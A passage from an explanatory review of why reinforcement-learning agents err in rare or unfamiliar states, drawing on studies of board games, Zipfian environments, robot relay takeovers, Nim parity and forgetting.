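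In order of frequency, the first 100 Oware positions were all openings, but beyond rank 164 more than 80% were endings. At that rank, the value loss jumped by up to a factor of ten in all but the largest networks. The positions on either side of the jump were about equally common, so their individual frequencies can't explain it. However, the boards went from nearly full before the jump to nearly empty after it.

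Neumann and Gros attribute these errors to limited capacity. A small network uses most of its capacity to fit the openings, and what it learns there helps little with endings, which look very different. Here again, the networks predicted the endings badly even though they were easier for search. In this account, errors depend on both how rare a position is and how much it resembles the ones the agent has practised most.

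### Does a larger network help?

In Connect Four, larger networks predicted values better, but their errors still rose with rank. In Oware, larger networks predicted endings better but openings worse. Playing strength in Oware first rose with network size and then fell, as it did in Checkers. The Oware agents had not reached perfect play, since others trained with different settings achieved higher ratings.

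Neumann and Gros followed the largest Oware network through training. Its loss on endings fell throughout, while its loss on openings fell, levelled off, and then rose. The network had learned the openings and then partly forgotten them, even though they were the positions it visited most. Getting better at endings did not make up for getting worse at openings, because search can handle most endings without much help from the network, while a mistake in the opening can affect the whole game.

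The proposed cause is that the correct predictions for openings keep changing. As both sides improve, the same opening may go from a likely draw to a likely win, but an ending with a clear winner keeps its value. This is a hypothesis, and the obvious remedy, removing all late turns from the training data, didn't stop large networks from getting worse. The evidence from Checkers is also weaker, because endings become common there gradually, so there is no clear point at which to look for a jump.

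Forgetting is also a problem for other small agents that learn through self-play. *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut* (2026) describes it as one of the main difficulties in training an agent for Tablut, a board game with an attacking and a defending side. Late in training, the agent's win rate against its own earlier versions fell from 70–80% to 52% as defender, but rose to 86% as attacker. The results aren't broken down by position, so they don't show what the agent forgot or whether forgetting caused the fall.

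A larger network also takes more computing to run, which leaves less for practice. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, looked for the best balance between network size and practice in Starpilot and Craftax, two video games with automatically generated levels. In both, the best use of ten times as much computing was a network about 2.7 times as large, measured by the computing it needs per frame, trained on about 3.7 times as many frames of play.

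The trend was less regular in part of the Craftax results. The larger of two networks did better with a small computing budget, worse with three times that budget, and better again with ten times. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the agents were replacing one skill with another. The agents had learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting when they learned to enter a dungeon. A skill that replaces an old one doesn't require extra capacity, so the smaller network benefited from seeing more frames for the same amount of computing. The agents' success rates at the two skills fit this explanation. The study measures overall performance rather than errors in rare states, but it also shows that more capacity doesn't guarantee that an agent keeps what it has learned.

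### Making situations rare on purpose

In a board game, rare positions also differ from common ones in their stage of the game and their difficulty. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by setting the frequencies themselves, as Ruoss and colleagues did in one test in their chess study. According to Neumann and Gros, networks solved chess puzzles better when the training positions were drawn evenly than when they were drawn as often as they occur in human games. This result concerns move quality, but the networks learned offline.

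Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Zipfian Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, built three environments in which some situations are common and others rare. The smallest, Zipf's Gridworld, has 20 maps with 20 objects on each. In every episode, the agent sees a picture of one object and must walk to it. Touching any other object ends the episode without reward. Each map keeps the same object positions and starting square in every episode, so the agent could succeed by memorising a route to each object.

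The frequencies of maps and targets both follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 2, so about 39% of training episodes have the most common target on the most common map. The test of rare situations uses the four rarest targets on the four rarest maps. Together, these 16 combinations come up about once in 18,000 training episodes.

Zipf's Playroom is a simulated room where the agent must lift a named object or put it in a named place, with 50 objects of very unequal frequency. Zipf's Labyrinth has 30 tasks in a 3D world. Chan and colleagues trained one group of agents with the tasks in their usual order of frequency and another with the order reversed. The table shows how a standard agent, trained with a method called IMPALA, performed on tests with the training frequencies, with all situations equally common, and with only the rarest situations. The Labyrinth scores are percentages of a human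 score, and the others are success rates.

| Environment | Training frequencies | All situations equally | Rarest situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 85% | 69% | 24% |
| Playroom, lifting | 99.9% | 65% | 59% |
| Playroom, putting | 98.7% (common objects only) | 62% | 49% |
| Labyrinth, usual order | 55% | 31% | 32% |
| Labyrinth, reversed order | 45% | 31% | 35% |

The Gridworld result is the clearest, because nothing in the design makes the rare maps harder, yet success fell from 85% to 24%. An agent that walked to a random object would succeed about one time in 20, so the agent had learned only a little about the rare situations. In the lifting task, the room contains three objects and a random choice succeeds a third of the time, so the 59% result is weaker than it looks. The putting task is the hardest test, because the agent practised putting only with common objects and had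 to combine that skill with its knowledge of rare ones.

The Labyrinth offers little support for a steady decline in performance as tasks become rarer. The agent did better when the test favoured the common tasks, but it did no worse on the six rarest tasks than on the average of all 30. The tasks differ so much that variation in their difficulty may hide the effect of frequency.

Chan and colleagues also tested whether the gap arises because agents influence which situations they experience. They trained an agent to approach a named object and, for comparison, an image classifier to say whether the object was on the left or the right. The classifier learned from labelled pictures, so it had no influence over what it saw. Both were almost perfect when objects appeared as often as they had in training, but on rare objects the agent scored 66% and the classifier 64%, where guessing would score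 50%. Unequal frequencies were therefore enough to produce a gap of this size, even when the learner's choices had no effect on what it saw.

### Which remedies helped?

Chan and colleagues tried several changes to the standard agent. In one, they trained the network to reconstruct the image it had just seen, and in some tests the instruction as well, so that it learned about objects even when it earned no reward. In another, adapted from a method called BYOL, they trained the network to predict its own internal description of what it saw. They also replaced the agent's memory with a transformer, the kind of network used in large language models. The table gives success in the rarest situations, with the Labyrinth tasks in their usual order.

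| Change | Gridworld | Lifting | Putting | Labyrinth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 59% | 49% | 32% |
| Reconstructing images | 29% | 62% | 55% | 35% |
| Reconstructing images and instructions | not tested | 66% | 58% | 34% |
| BYOL | 3% | 53% | 50% | 27% |
| Transformer memory | 22% | 46% | 43% | 5% |

Reconstruction helped a little in every environment, but the gains were small compared with the variation between runs. Chan and colleagues trained only three agents of each kind and warn against reading much into the differences. Rare situations need a separate score because overall success can rise without any improvement in them. In the Gridworld, the transformer raised success across all situations from 69% to 82% but didn't improve it in the rarest ones.

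Prioritised replay also helped. This method stores past experiences and repeats most often those whose outcomes differed most from the agent's predictions. Chan and colleagues tested it in the putting task with another learning method, R2D2. Agents succeeded with rare objects 44% of the time with prioritised replay and 36% without it.

A follow-up paper, *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments* (Fernandes, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025), gives the agent a store of past situations. When the agent meets a similar situation, it retrieves the network's internal state from the earlier one and uses that as an extra input. A second mechanism selects unusual images to store. It trains the network to recognise an image and a distorted copy as the same thing, and treats images on which the network keeps doing badly as rare.

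Success in the rarest situations rose from 0% to 25% in a smaller Gridworld, from 33% to 56% in a new 3D environment, and from 5% to 32% in a Labyrinth cut down to six tasks. The memory alone accounted for the whole improvement in the Gridworld, but choosing rare images to keep also helped in the other two environments.

These gains are uncertain because the rare test is so small. Fernandes and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original results on the full Gridworld, so they used 10 maps with 10 objects each. This left only four combinations in the rare test, two objects on each of two maps. When they varied the method's settings, the rare score was always close to 0%, 25% or 50%, as expected if the agent had fully learned none, one or two of the four. The improvement from 0% to 25% may mean only that the agent learned a single route.

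Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) found a similar all-or-nothing pattern in small language models. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, they trained models from scratch on a puzzle game and then improved them with rewards, using groups of attempts at each problem. When the right action was rare, a training run either learned to use it everywhere or never learned it. The outcome depended on the expected number of groups that included a success with that action, and about 35 such groups gave an even chance of learning it. Changing the model's size from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) moved this threshold but didn't remove it.

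The study is about rare actions rather than rare states, so the figure of 35 doesn't apply to board positions. But the study suggests another explanation for the smooth curve in Connect Four. If each position had its own threshold, an average over thousands of positions could rise gradually even though the agent had learned some of them well and others hardly at all.

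## What happens when an agent is put in a state that its own play avoids?

Researchers have started agents in states that their own play avoids in a video game, in simulations of walking robots, and in two games where a formula gives the best move. Most of the agents did far worse than in the states they normally reach, although a few did nearly as well. In Nim, one agent also failed in the opening position, which it had met in every training game.

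### One filled segment in Amidar

In Amidar, the player moves along the lines of a grid and earns reward for each line segment it crosses for the first time. Five enemies move along the same lines, and the game ends when one touches the player. Witty and colleagues trained a deep Q-network to play the game. A deep Q-network is a neural network that receives the last few screen images and estimates the future reward of each possible move. Every game began from the same position and the enemies followed the same schedule, so a route that worked once would work every time.

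In their main example, Witty and colleagues filled in one segment before the game began and changed nothing else. This put the player slightly closer to completing the level, but the agent earned only about a tenth of its usual reward. The benchmark agent trained on such boards did far better, so the altered board itself was not much harder.

Normal play never starts with filled segments, because a segment fills only when the player crosses it. The two most harmful edits were filling segments and moving the player's starting place. After these edits, the agent mostly stood still, and many games ended before it had crossed any segments.

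The failures were milder in off-path states, where the agent took over partway through a game. In the sample games that Witty and colleagues plot, the agent survived longer from these states than on the edited boards, and its predictions were closer to the reward it then got. But it overestimated its reward in both off-path and unreachable states. In ordinary games, its prediction errors were small, and it underestimated about as often as it overestimated. The researchers trained benchmark agents only for the edited boards, so the off-path results don't separate the agent's mistakes from the difficulty of the positions.

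Narrow experience seems to be a large part of the cause. An agent with the same network design as the standard agent, but trained with 50 random moves at the start of each game, earned nearly twice as much when it took over from human players and on the edited boards. Longer training of the usual kind raised the standard agent's reward in the ordinary game, but versions saved earlier in training did slightly better in the altered states.

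### Taking over from another agent

*Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) tested agents only in states that another skilled agent had reached and handled well. This avoids a problem with edited boards, which might seem unfair because they never occur in a real game. The agents controlled four simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid. These are control tasks rather than games, but falling over is clearly equivalent to losing, because the simulator then stops the episode.

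Lan and colleagues trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of robot and learning method. Each agent completed 200 episodes, and they kept the 100 with the highest reward. They picked five moments from each of these episodes and had a different agent take control at each one. The new agent failed if the robot fell within 500 steps. The original agents rarely fell from the same states, so it was possible to stay upright from them.

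The table compares two common learning methods, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and SAC (soft actor-critic). In each case, the agent that took over had trained with the same method as the agent it replaced, but from a different random starting point.

| Robot | PPO, original agent | PPO, new agent | SAC, original agent | SAC, new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% | 81.6% | 0.9% | 38.0% |
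| Walker2d | 0.0% | 70.1% | 0.8% | 26.9% |
| Hopper | 0.9% | 56.5% | 0.4% | 32.6% |
| Ant | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% |

Three of the four robots often fell after a change of agent, and some pairings of different methods led to even more falls. The highest failure rate was 96.2%. SAC agents generally did best, probably because the method rewards them for varying their actions, which widens their experience. The fourth robot, the Ant, rarely fell under any method, which Lan and colleagues attribute to the stability of its four legs. An agent can therefore move clumsily in an unfamiliar state without failing, if the task doesn't require precise control.

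Video of the Humanoid suggests why the others fell. Each agent balances by holding the upper body in one fixed posture, which differs from agent to agent. An agent that takes over has to move the robot from the old posture into its own without losing balance, which it never had to do in its own episodes. Most of the falls came soon after the takeover. With SAC agents on the Humanoid, about 31% of takeovers failed within 100 steps and 38% within 500.

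When Lan and colleagues let the Humanoid carry on after a fall and counted only very low rewards as failures, the SAC agents still failed about 31% of the time, so a strict definition of falling doesn't explain the result.

These agents were less overconfident than the one in Amidar. On the Humanoid, SAC agents' estimates of their future reward averaged 590 in their own states. In other SAC agents' states, the estimates averaged 305 when the agent went on to succeed and 103 when it fell. The estimates were therefore of some use in predicting falls, though they were too low in states that the agent could handle. On the Hopper, they were almost useless for predicting failure, averaging 355 before a success and 337 before a failure.

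Lan and colleagues then changed the training so that most episodes began from a state the agent had visited earlier. Each time, they drew five such states and used the one with the lowest estimated reward. In Humanoid states reached by other SAC agents, the SAC agents' failure rate fell from 38% to 6%, without extra training steps or any loss of reward in ordinary episodes. A network of the same size could therefore handle these states, and the standard agents lacked practice in recovering from them. Keeping all past experience for the network to train on, without restarting from old states, lowered the rate only to 34%.

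### An opponent that should have been easier

Researchers can also rule out difficulty as the cause by making the unfamiliar test easier than the training. Raghu, Irpan and colleagues (2018) did this in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* In the version of the game they used, an attacker tries to move at least one piece up to the top level of a board, level K. On each turn, the attacker divides the pieces into two sets. The defender destroys one set, and every piece in the other moves up a level.

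The best move for the defender follows from a quantity called the potential. If n(i) is the number of pieces on level i, then

potential = Σ n(i) / 2^(K − i), summed over all levels i.

If the defender chose by tossing a coin, a piece on level i would have to survive K − i tosses to reach the top, which has a probability of 1/2^(K − i). The potential is therefore the average number of pieces that would reach the top. If the potential is below 1, the defender can always win by destroying the set with the higher potential each turn. The remaining set then has a potential below 1/2, which doubles when its pieces move up but stays below 1. A single piece at the top has a potential of 1, so no piece can get there.

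Suppose the top is level 3, and there is one piece on each of levels 2, 1 and 0. Their potentials are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which total 7/8, so the defender can win. The attacker puts the piece on level 2 in one set and the other two pieces in the other. A defender that counts pieces would destroy the pair, and the remaining piece would move up to level 3 and win. The defender should instead destroy the single piece, because its potential of 1/2 is greater than the pair's total of 3/8.

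Raghu and colleagues trained defenders against an attacker that played perfectly, dividing the potential as evenly as possible. The games began with a potential of 0.95, which leaves little room for error. They then tested the defenders against an attacker that split the potential unevenly, putting only 10% to 40% of it in the smaller set. This attacker is weaker, and a defender that knew the formula would beat it more easily, but the trained defenders did clearly worse against it than against the perfect attacker. Defenders trained against an attacker that was also learning handled the uneven splits noticeably better.

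Raghu and colleagues also trained some defenders only on similar starting positions, and these defenders performed significantly worse when the mix of positions changed. Training can't cover every starting position, because the number of positions grows extremely fast with the number of levels. With 20 levels, their estimate implies at least 2^100 positions with a potential of exactly 1.

Some of the errors were elementary. When one set held a single piece and the other was empty, a trained defender sometimes destroyed the empty set, and did so more often in games with more levels. This wastes a turn, but it loses the game only if the piece is one step from the top.

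For the same reason, a move can depart from the formula without being an unforced error. Raghu and colleagues call a move a fatal mistake if it turns a won position into a lost one, which is an unforced error on a win–loss scale. They also trained networks on examples of the same states labelled with the correct move. These networks chose the correct move more often than the defenders did, but they made more fatal mistakes and won fewer games.

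### Champions and experts at Nim

In Nim, two players take turns choosing one of several heaps and removing any number of counters from it. Whoever takes the last counter wins. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022; last revised January 2026) uses Nim to distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent. An expert finds a best move in every position that legal play can produce.

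One of their examples shows how much less a champion may need to know than an expert. Suppose a game begins with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player should take both counters from the larger heap. The players then take the remaining 100 counters one at a time, starting with the opponent, so the first player takes the last one and wins. An agent that has memorised this single opening move is a champion. If some of the single counters have gone but the heap of two remains, the right move is to take both counters from that heap when the number of single counters is even, and one when it is odd. An expert therefore has to tell odd from even for any number up to 100, which a champion that moves first never needs to do.

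The rule for ordinary Nim also depends on odd and even numbers. Write the size of each heap in binary and count the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against best play. Otherwise, the player can win by making every column even. Take heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
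| Number of 1s | 2 (even) | 1 (odd) | 2 (even) |

Only the twos column is odd. Taking two counters from the heap of 3 leaves 1, which makes that column even without changing the others. The opponent then has to change one heap, which makes at least one column odd, and the player can always make them all even again. Since an empty board has only even columns, the player who keeps doing this takes the last counter. The exclusive-or sum, or nim-sum, has a 1 for each odd column and a 0 for each even one. When it is zero, the player to move is losing.

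Zhou and Riis used the AlphaZero method to train agents on boards with five, six and seven heaps. The first five heaps hold 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the sixth holds 11 and the seventh holds 13. The table shows which move the trained network preferred in five positions, and whether tree search corrected the wrong choices. The percentages are the probabilities the network gave to its preferred move.

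| Heaps | Network's preferred move | Correct? | Did search correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 (start) | take all 9 from the last heap (97.9%) | yes | not needed |
| 1, 3, 5, 5, 9 | take 8 from the last heap (97.4%) | no | no |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 (start) | take 2 from the heap of 3 (92.8%) | yes | not needed |
| 1, 3, 3, 5, 4, 10 | take 3 from the last heap (47.4%) | no | yes, by 65,536 simulations |
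| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 (start) | no clear preference | no | no |

On five heaps, the agent opens well but isn't an expert, because it gets wrong a position only one move from the start. Its own play avoids this position because, as first player, it takes the whole heap of nine. The correct move in the position is to take seven, but search didn't find it in more than four million simulations because it spends more time on moves the network already prefers. By calculation, only about nine of those simulations tried the winning move.

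With six heaps, the network was less confident in its wrong answer, so the search was more likely to try other moves. But the agent used only 60 simulations per move in its games, far fewer than it needed to find the winning move in that position.

### Lack of practice or parity?

Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the seven-heap result, because every training game began from that position. It has three winning moves, and the agent didn't find any of them in more than four million simulations. Kong and colleagues' standard Chomp agents likewise got the first move wrong in every recorded game.

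Zhou and Riis blame parity, whether a number is odd or even. Changing a single digit in a column changes its parity, so a network has to take every digit into account. Covering a small part of a Nim position can remove all useful information about who is winning, whereas a player who sees most of a chess or Go board can usually guess who is ahead. A network learns through many small improvements, but a partly correct parity rule may predict no better than a guess.

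Self-play makes this harder because its game results are unreliable labels, especially while the agent is weak. Earlier work by Zhou and Riis found that even a modest share of wrong labels can leave a network no better than chance at determining the parity of a moderately long string of digits.

If they are right, some errors would remain however often an agent practised a position.

Zhou and Riis ran two experiments to test this explanation. In one, they replaced the network with a table that stores a separate entry for each position, and trained it on five-heap Nim with the same settings. The table learned the best move in about 80% of positions, roughly twice the network's rate. Self-play therefore supplied enough information to learn the best move in many positions where the network got it wrong.

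The other experiment used the same network but changed the rules of the game. One player could take counters only from the first, third and fifth heaps, and the other only from the second and fourth. In this version, the best plan is always to take one counter, to keep as many turns as possible, and parity no longer matters. The network learned this within ten rounds of training.

Both results fit the parity explanation, but the changed game is a weak comparison. "Always take one" is about as simple as a rule can be, so the network's success doesn't show that it could learn a harder rule that doesn't involve parity. Zhou and Riis also tested only one main type of network, which reads the heaps in order even though order doesn't matter in Nim. They suggest trying networks that ignore the order and don't claim to have proved that AlphaZero can't master the game.

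Some of the paper's accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. The network correctly predicted who would win in 90% of five-heap positions, over 60% of six-heap positions and about 50% of seven-heap positions. The paper compares the last figure with random guessing. But only 384 of the 3,840 five-heap positions are lost for the player to move, so a network that called every position a win would also score 90% on five heaps, and it would be right in about 94% of all seven-heap positions. The 90% score is therefore no evidence that the network had learned the rule. The network's choice of moves is better evidence, and that was also close to random on seven heaps.

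Evidence from Chomp suggests that the labels may matter as much as the network. Chomp, like Nim, is an impartial game, meaning that both players have the same moves available. When Kong and colleagues gave their network correct labels from an oracle, it made few or no errors in its own games. Chomp's best moves don't follow Nim's simple binary rule, so this doesn't show that correct labels would be enough in Nim.

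Parity can't explain the failures in the attacker-defender game either. That game's formula is a weighted sum, which even a network without hidden layers can represent, yet the defenders still did worse against an easier but unfamiliar attacker. In the relay tests, extra practice from unusual states removed most of the failures. Lack of practice and a rule that is hard to learn are therefore separate causes of error, and both can affect the same agent. Telling them apart requires checking the agent's moves in its most familiar positions as well as in unfamiliar ones.

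### Strong chess and Go programs

Stronger programs have similar weaknesses, although search often makes up for them. Zhou and Riis tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that uses the AlphaZero method, on a position built to work like a small game of Nim. The network gave a losing pawn move 50.4% of its preference, but search found the winning move after looking at only a few positions. In another position, from a game between Leela and the chess program Stockfish, White could force checkmate in five moves, but Leela's search examined more than a million positions without finding the mate. According to Zhou and Riis, the alpha-beta search in traditional chess programs would typically find it almost at once.

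In Go, opponents have beaten programs far stronger than any human by leading them into unusual positions, where the programs make mistakes that human amateurs can easily learn to avoid. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to do this, and one of the researchers learned to win in the same way without a computer's help. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three kinds of defence, including extra training on such positions. The defences worked against some of the known attacks, but newly trained opponents could still beat every defended program. The paper suggests self-play as a likely cause of this weakness, because a program that only plays against its equal may have little reason to explore such positions.

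## Why do errors collect in rarely visited states?

Extra practice removed most of the failures in the relay tests, but "lack of practice" covers several different problems. An agent may have tried each move too few times to tell which is best. Its mistakes may come up so rarely that correcting them hardly changes its average score. It may have learned the right move and then forgotten it. Or several rules may fit its training episodes and give different moves only in states it hasn't seen. These causes can occur together, but each should produce a different pattern of errors.

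### Too few trials

Suppose a state offers two moves, one that wins 60% of the time and one that wins 40%, given how both sides play afterwards. An agent tries each move n times and keeps the one with more wins, choosing at random if they tie. When n = 1, the probability that the worse move wins and the better one loses is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The moves tie with probability 0.48, and the agent then picks the worse one half the time, so its total chance of a wrong choice is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40.

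| Trials of each move | Wrong choice, 60% against 40% | Wrong choice, 52% against 48% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 48% |
| 10 | 19% | 43% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 29% |
| 2,600 | practically 0 | 0.2% |

The number of trials needed is roughly proportional to 1/d², where d is the difference between the two win rates. When the difference is one-fifth as large, the agent needs about 25 times as many trials.

Confusing two moves with similar win rates loses the agent 4 wins in 100 games rather than 20. But these win rates depend on how well the players continue. If weak opponents in training often fail to punish a losing move, it may win nearly as often as a sound one, but an oracle will still count it as a full error.

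Agents try some moves in a state more often than others. Fourteen visits to a state with seven legal moves would be enough to try each move twice, but most agents soon favour whichever move did best at first. If a good move leads to a loss the first time, the agent may not try it again for a long time.

If this were the only cause, errors would fall steadily as visits increased, even for an agent that stored each state separately in a table. The smooth rise in Connect Four prediction errors with rarity fits this pattern. But a network also learns from similar states, so the number of visits to one state understates how much relevant training the network has had.

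### Little to gain from correcting a rare error

Training aims to maximise average return, which gives common states more influence than rare ones. A result called the performance difference lemma, which Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, use in one of their proofs, makes this exact. It compares the average returns of any two policies. For an agent and a perfect player, both facing a perfect opponent and with no discount for later rewards, it becomes:

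loss in average return = Σ n(s) × e(s), summed over all states s.

Here n(s) is the average number of times the agent visits state s in an episode, and e(s) is its average error per visit. If the agent visits a state once in 10,000 episodes and makes a one-point error on half of those visits, the state contributes 1/10,000 × 1/2 × 1 = 0.00005 points per episode. A state that it visits once every episode, with a one-point error on one in 1,000 visits, contributes 0.001 points, or 20 times as much.

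Training can therefore raise the agent's average return while making its play in rare states worse. Suppose a change to the network removes a tenth of the errors in the common state but makes the agent err every time in the rare one. The agent gains 0.0001 points per episode in the common state and loses 0.00005 in the rare one, so its average return goes up. If the agent's own policy never reaches a state, n(s) is zero, and even the worst possible error there doesn't lower its average return.

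The same weighting affects each training step, because agents usually learn from batches of positions from their own games. If an agent makes 20 moves per game, a state that occurs once in 10,000 games accounts for one position in 200,000. About one in 100 batches of 2,000 positions would include it.

In a table, this would only slow learning, because improving one entry doesn't change any other. In a shared network, improving the estimate for one state can worsen the estimate for another. A larger network should reduce this interference, but the Oware results show that it doesn't always. A thousand rare states like the one above together lose the agent 0.05 points per episode, so many rare errors can noticeably lower its average even when no single state matters much.

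High stakes can raise e(s), but the agent still has to reach the state to learn from it. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (2020) describes agents that learned first from demonstrations and then from rewards. Rewards were exponentially larger in the later parts of the task, but the agents reached those parts less often. Most updates therefore came from the early parts and overwrote what the agents had learned about the later ones. The agents became more successful on the early parts and significantly less successful on the later ones.

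### Forgetting states the agent has learned to avoid

Some states become rare because the agent improves. Early in training, it often reaches bad states and learns to avoid them. Its new episodes then no longer contain those states, but its network continues to change.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates this with a small problem called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a height between 0 at the bottom and 1 at the top. Each step moves the player 0.01 up or down, plus some random noise, and earns a reward equal to the new height. Going past either end is fatal. A player that starts at 0.5 and always climbs collects about 38 points before falling off the top after 50 steps. A player that stays near 0.9 collects as much every 42 steps without falling.

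A deep Q-network with one hidden layer quickly learned to stay on the hill, but with more training it switched to climbing in every state and fell off again. In Cart-Pole, a standard test in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the same kind of network kept failing at a constant rate, although both problems have exact solutions.

Lipton and colleagues attribute the errors to the shared network and the shape of the reward. While the agent avoids the edge, it trains on states where higher is better, and its new episodes include no counterexamples near the top. If the agent stored its values in a table instead, the entries for the edge would stay unchanged until it went back there.

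Many agents draw training examples from a replay buffer, a store of past moves. A buffer that holds only recent moves eventually loses the old falls. Even if the buffer keeps every move, those falls make up a smaller share of it as it grows. For example, 1,000 early moves near the edge make up 10% of the first 10,000 moves, but only 0.1% of the first million.

Their remedy was a second network that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, even when the dangerous ones become rare. The agent subtracts this probability, multiplied by a fixed weight λ, from the estimated value of entering a state. In Adventure Seeker, every agent with this penalty stopped falling within 14 runs.

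The penalty need not lower average reward much. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in danger at most a fraction ε of the time, an accurate penalty lowers the best achievable average reward by at most λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the reduction is at most 0.0005. Training can make the agent much more cautious in rare states with almost no effect on average reward, because those states have so little weight in the average.

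However, the penalty's success does not clearly show that forgetting causes the errors, because the penalty also changes what the agent is rewarded for. When Lipton and colleagues instead trained the network more often on stored catastrophes, it did no better than the standard agent. They suspect that the agent needs earlier warning. In Cart-Pole, a warning five moves ahead came too late to keep the pole from falling, so they extended it to 20 moves.

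*Trial without Error* (2017) tests forgetting more directly. One agent kept taking catastrophic actions despite a large penalty for them. Its policy was partly random, so some of these actions could have been bad luck. To check, the researchers made the agent always choose its top-rated action, and they also stopped it from learning. The results strongly suggested that forgetting was the problem. After another agent mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. A shortage of trials wouldn't explain why the agent repeatedly learned to avoid an action and then became likely to take it again.

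More recent work finds forgetting in ordinary training too. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, measure it by training a learner on data drawn from its own predictions. These data contain nothing new, so on average the predictions shouldn't change, and any change counts as forgetting. They found forgetting in every deep-learning setting they tested, including a deep Q-network learning Cart-Pole. In some other tests, moderate forgetting accompanied faster learning, so preventing all of it may not be desirable. Their measure doesn't show whether forgetting is worst in states the agent no longer visits.

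According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025), forgetting occurs even when an agent learns a single task, but a large replay buffer mostly hides it. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained for 500,000 steps to park a vehicle in a perpendicular space, then switched to diagonal spaces. PPO, which discards its old episodes, soon got much worse at perpendicular parking. SAC, which replays them, kept the skill until about step 1.25 million, by which time few of the old examples remained in its buffer. Reversing the order of the tasks gave a similar result.

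These tasks change abruptly, whereas a board-game agent gradually stops visiting some positions, many of which resemble positions it still plays. It is unclear how much this resemblance reduces forgetting. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the relationship between task similarity and forgetting as an open problem that nobody has yet quantified in reinforcement learning.

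Programmers of board games have noticed similar failures, though these are observations rather than controlled experiments. On a chess-programming forum in 2019, chrisw, in *SL vs RL*, described a network that gave a probability of only about 0.005 to capturing an undefended queen. It had learned from sensible games, in which players hardly ever leave a queen to be taken. Rémi Coulom, who was working on Go, replied that self-play has the same problem because the network rapidly forgets the weak moves of its early games. This matters even for positions that never occur in the agent's own games, because tree search examines bad moves, and they may look good if the network has forgotten how to punish them.

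### Several rules can fit the same episodes

An agent can also remember its training perfectly and still choose the wrong move. For example, the two tic-tac-toe rules agreed in every training game, so an agent could not learn which is right from more games with the same opening.

Ghosh and colleagues study what an agent should do about this kind of uncertainty. In one of their tasks, the agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses which of ten labels fits. A wrong guess loses the agent one point, and it must guess again, up to 20 times. They trained a deep Q-network on 10,000 pictures. On new pictures, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label until it reached the limit.

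If the first guess is right for 90% of new pictures, the agent that repeats itself makes 0.1 × 20 = 2 wrong guesses per picture on average. Choosing at random after the first mistake would reduce this to about 0.9. Ruling out each label that has failed would reduce it to 0.5, even if the agent couldn't tell which of the remaining labels was more likely. All three methods would score the same on training pictures that the network had learned perfectly, so the training score gives no reason to prefer one.

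An agent without memory can't rule out labels it has already tried, but it can vary its guesses. Ghosh and colleagues show that it should choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of that label's chance of being right. If two labels have chances of 80% and 20%, it should guess them in a ratio of 2 to 1. It then makes an average of 0.8 wrong guesses per picture. If it always chose the likelier label, it would get stuck on one picture in five.

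The general theory treats each new episode as taking place in an environment drawn at random from all those consistent with the training episodes, with more plausible environments more likely to be drawn. The agent sees the current state but not which environment it is in. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP (partially observed Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything relevant, and "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. If the probabilities correctly describe how plausible each environment is, an agent's average return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return in the real test.

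When an agent can't tell which environment it is in, its best policy may differ from the best policy for every possible environment. Suppose there are two equally likely environments and three moves. Moving left earns 1 point in the first environment and loses 2 in the second, moving right does the reverse, and waiting earns nothing. Moving left or right loses half a point on average, so the agent should wait. An oracle that knew the environment would count waiting as an unforced error in both cases. So some of the errors an oracle finds in unfamiliar states may be sensible caution.

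### The maze experiment

In a maze, the agent sees the whole layout from above, so in principle it can work out the shortest route. Standard training rewards it for learning such routes in the training mazes. In a new maze, however, the agent can get stuck, as Ghosh (2021) explains in a blog post also called *Why generalization in RL is difficult*. If it walks into a wall, its position doesn't change, so a policy that depends only on the current state chooses the same move again. An agent that doubles back can get caught in a loop for the same reason.

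Ghosh and colleagues tested a remedy on Maze and three other video games from Procgen, a collection of games with automatically generated levels. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game, then played levels drawn from the full range. The standard agent used PPO with a bonus for varying its moves.

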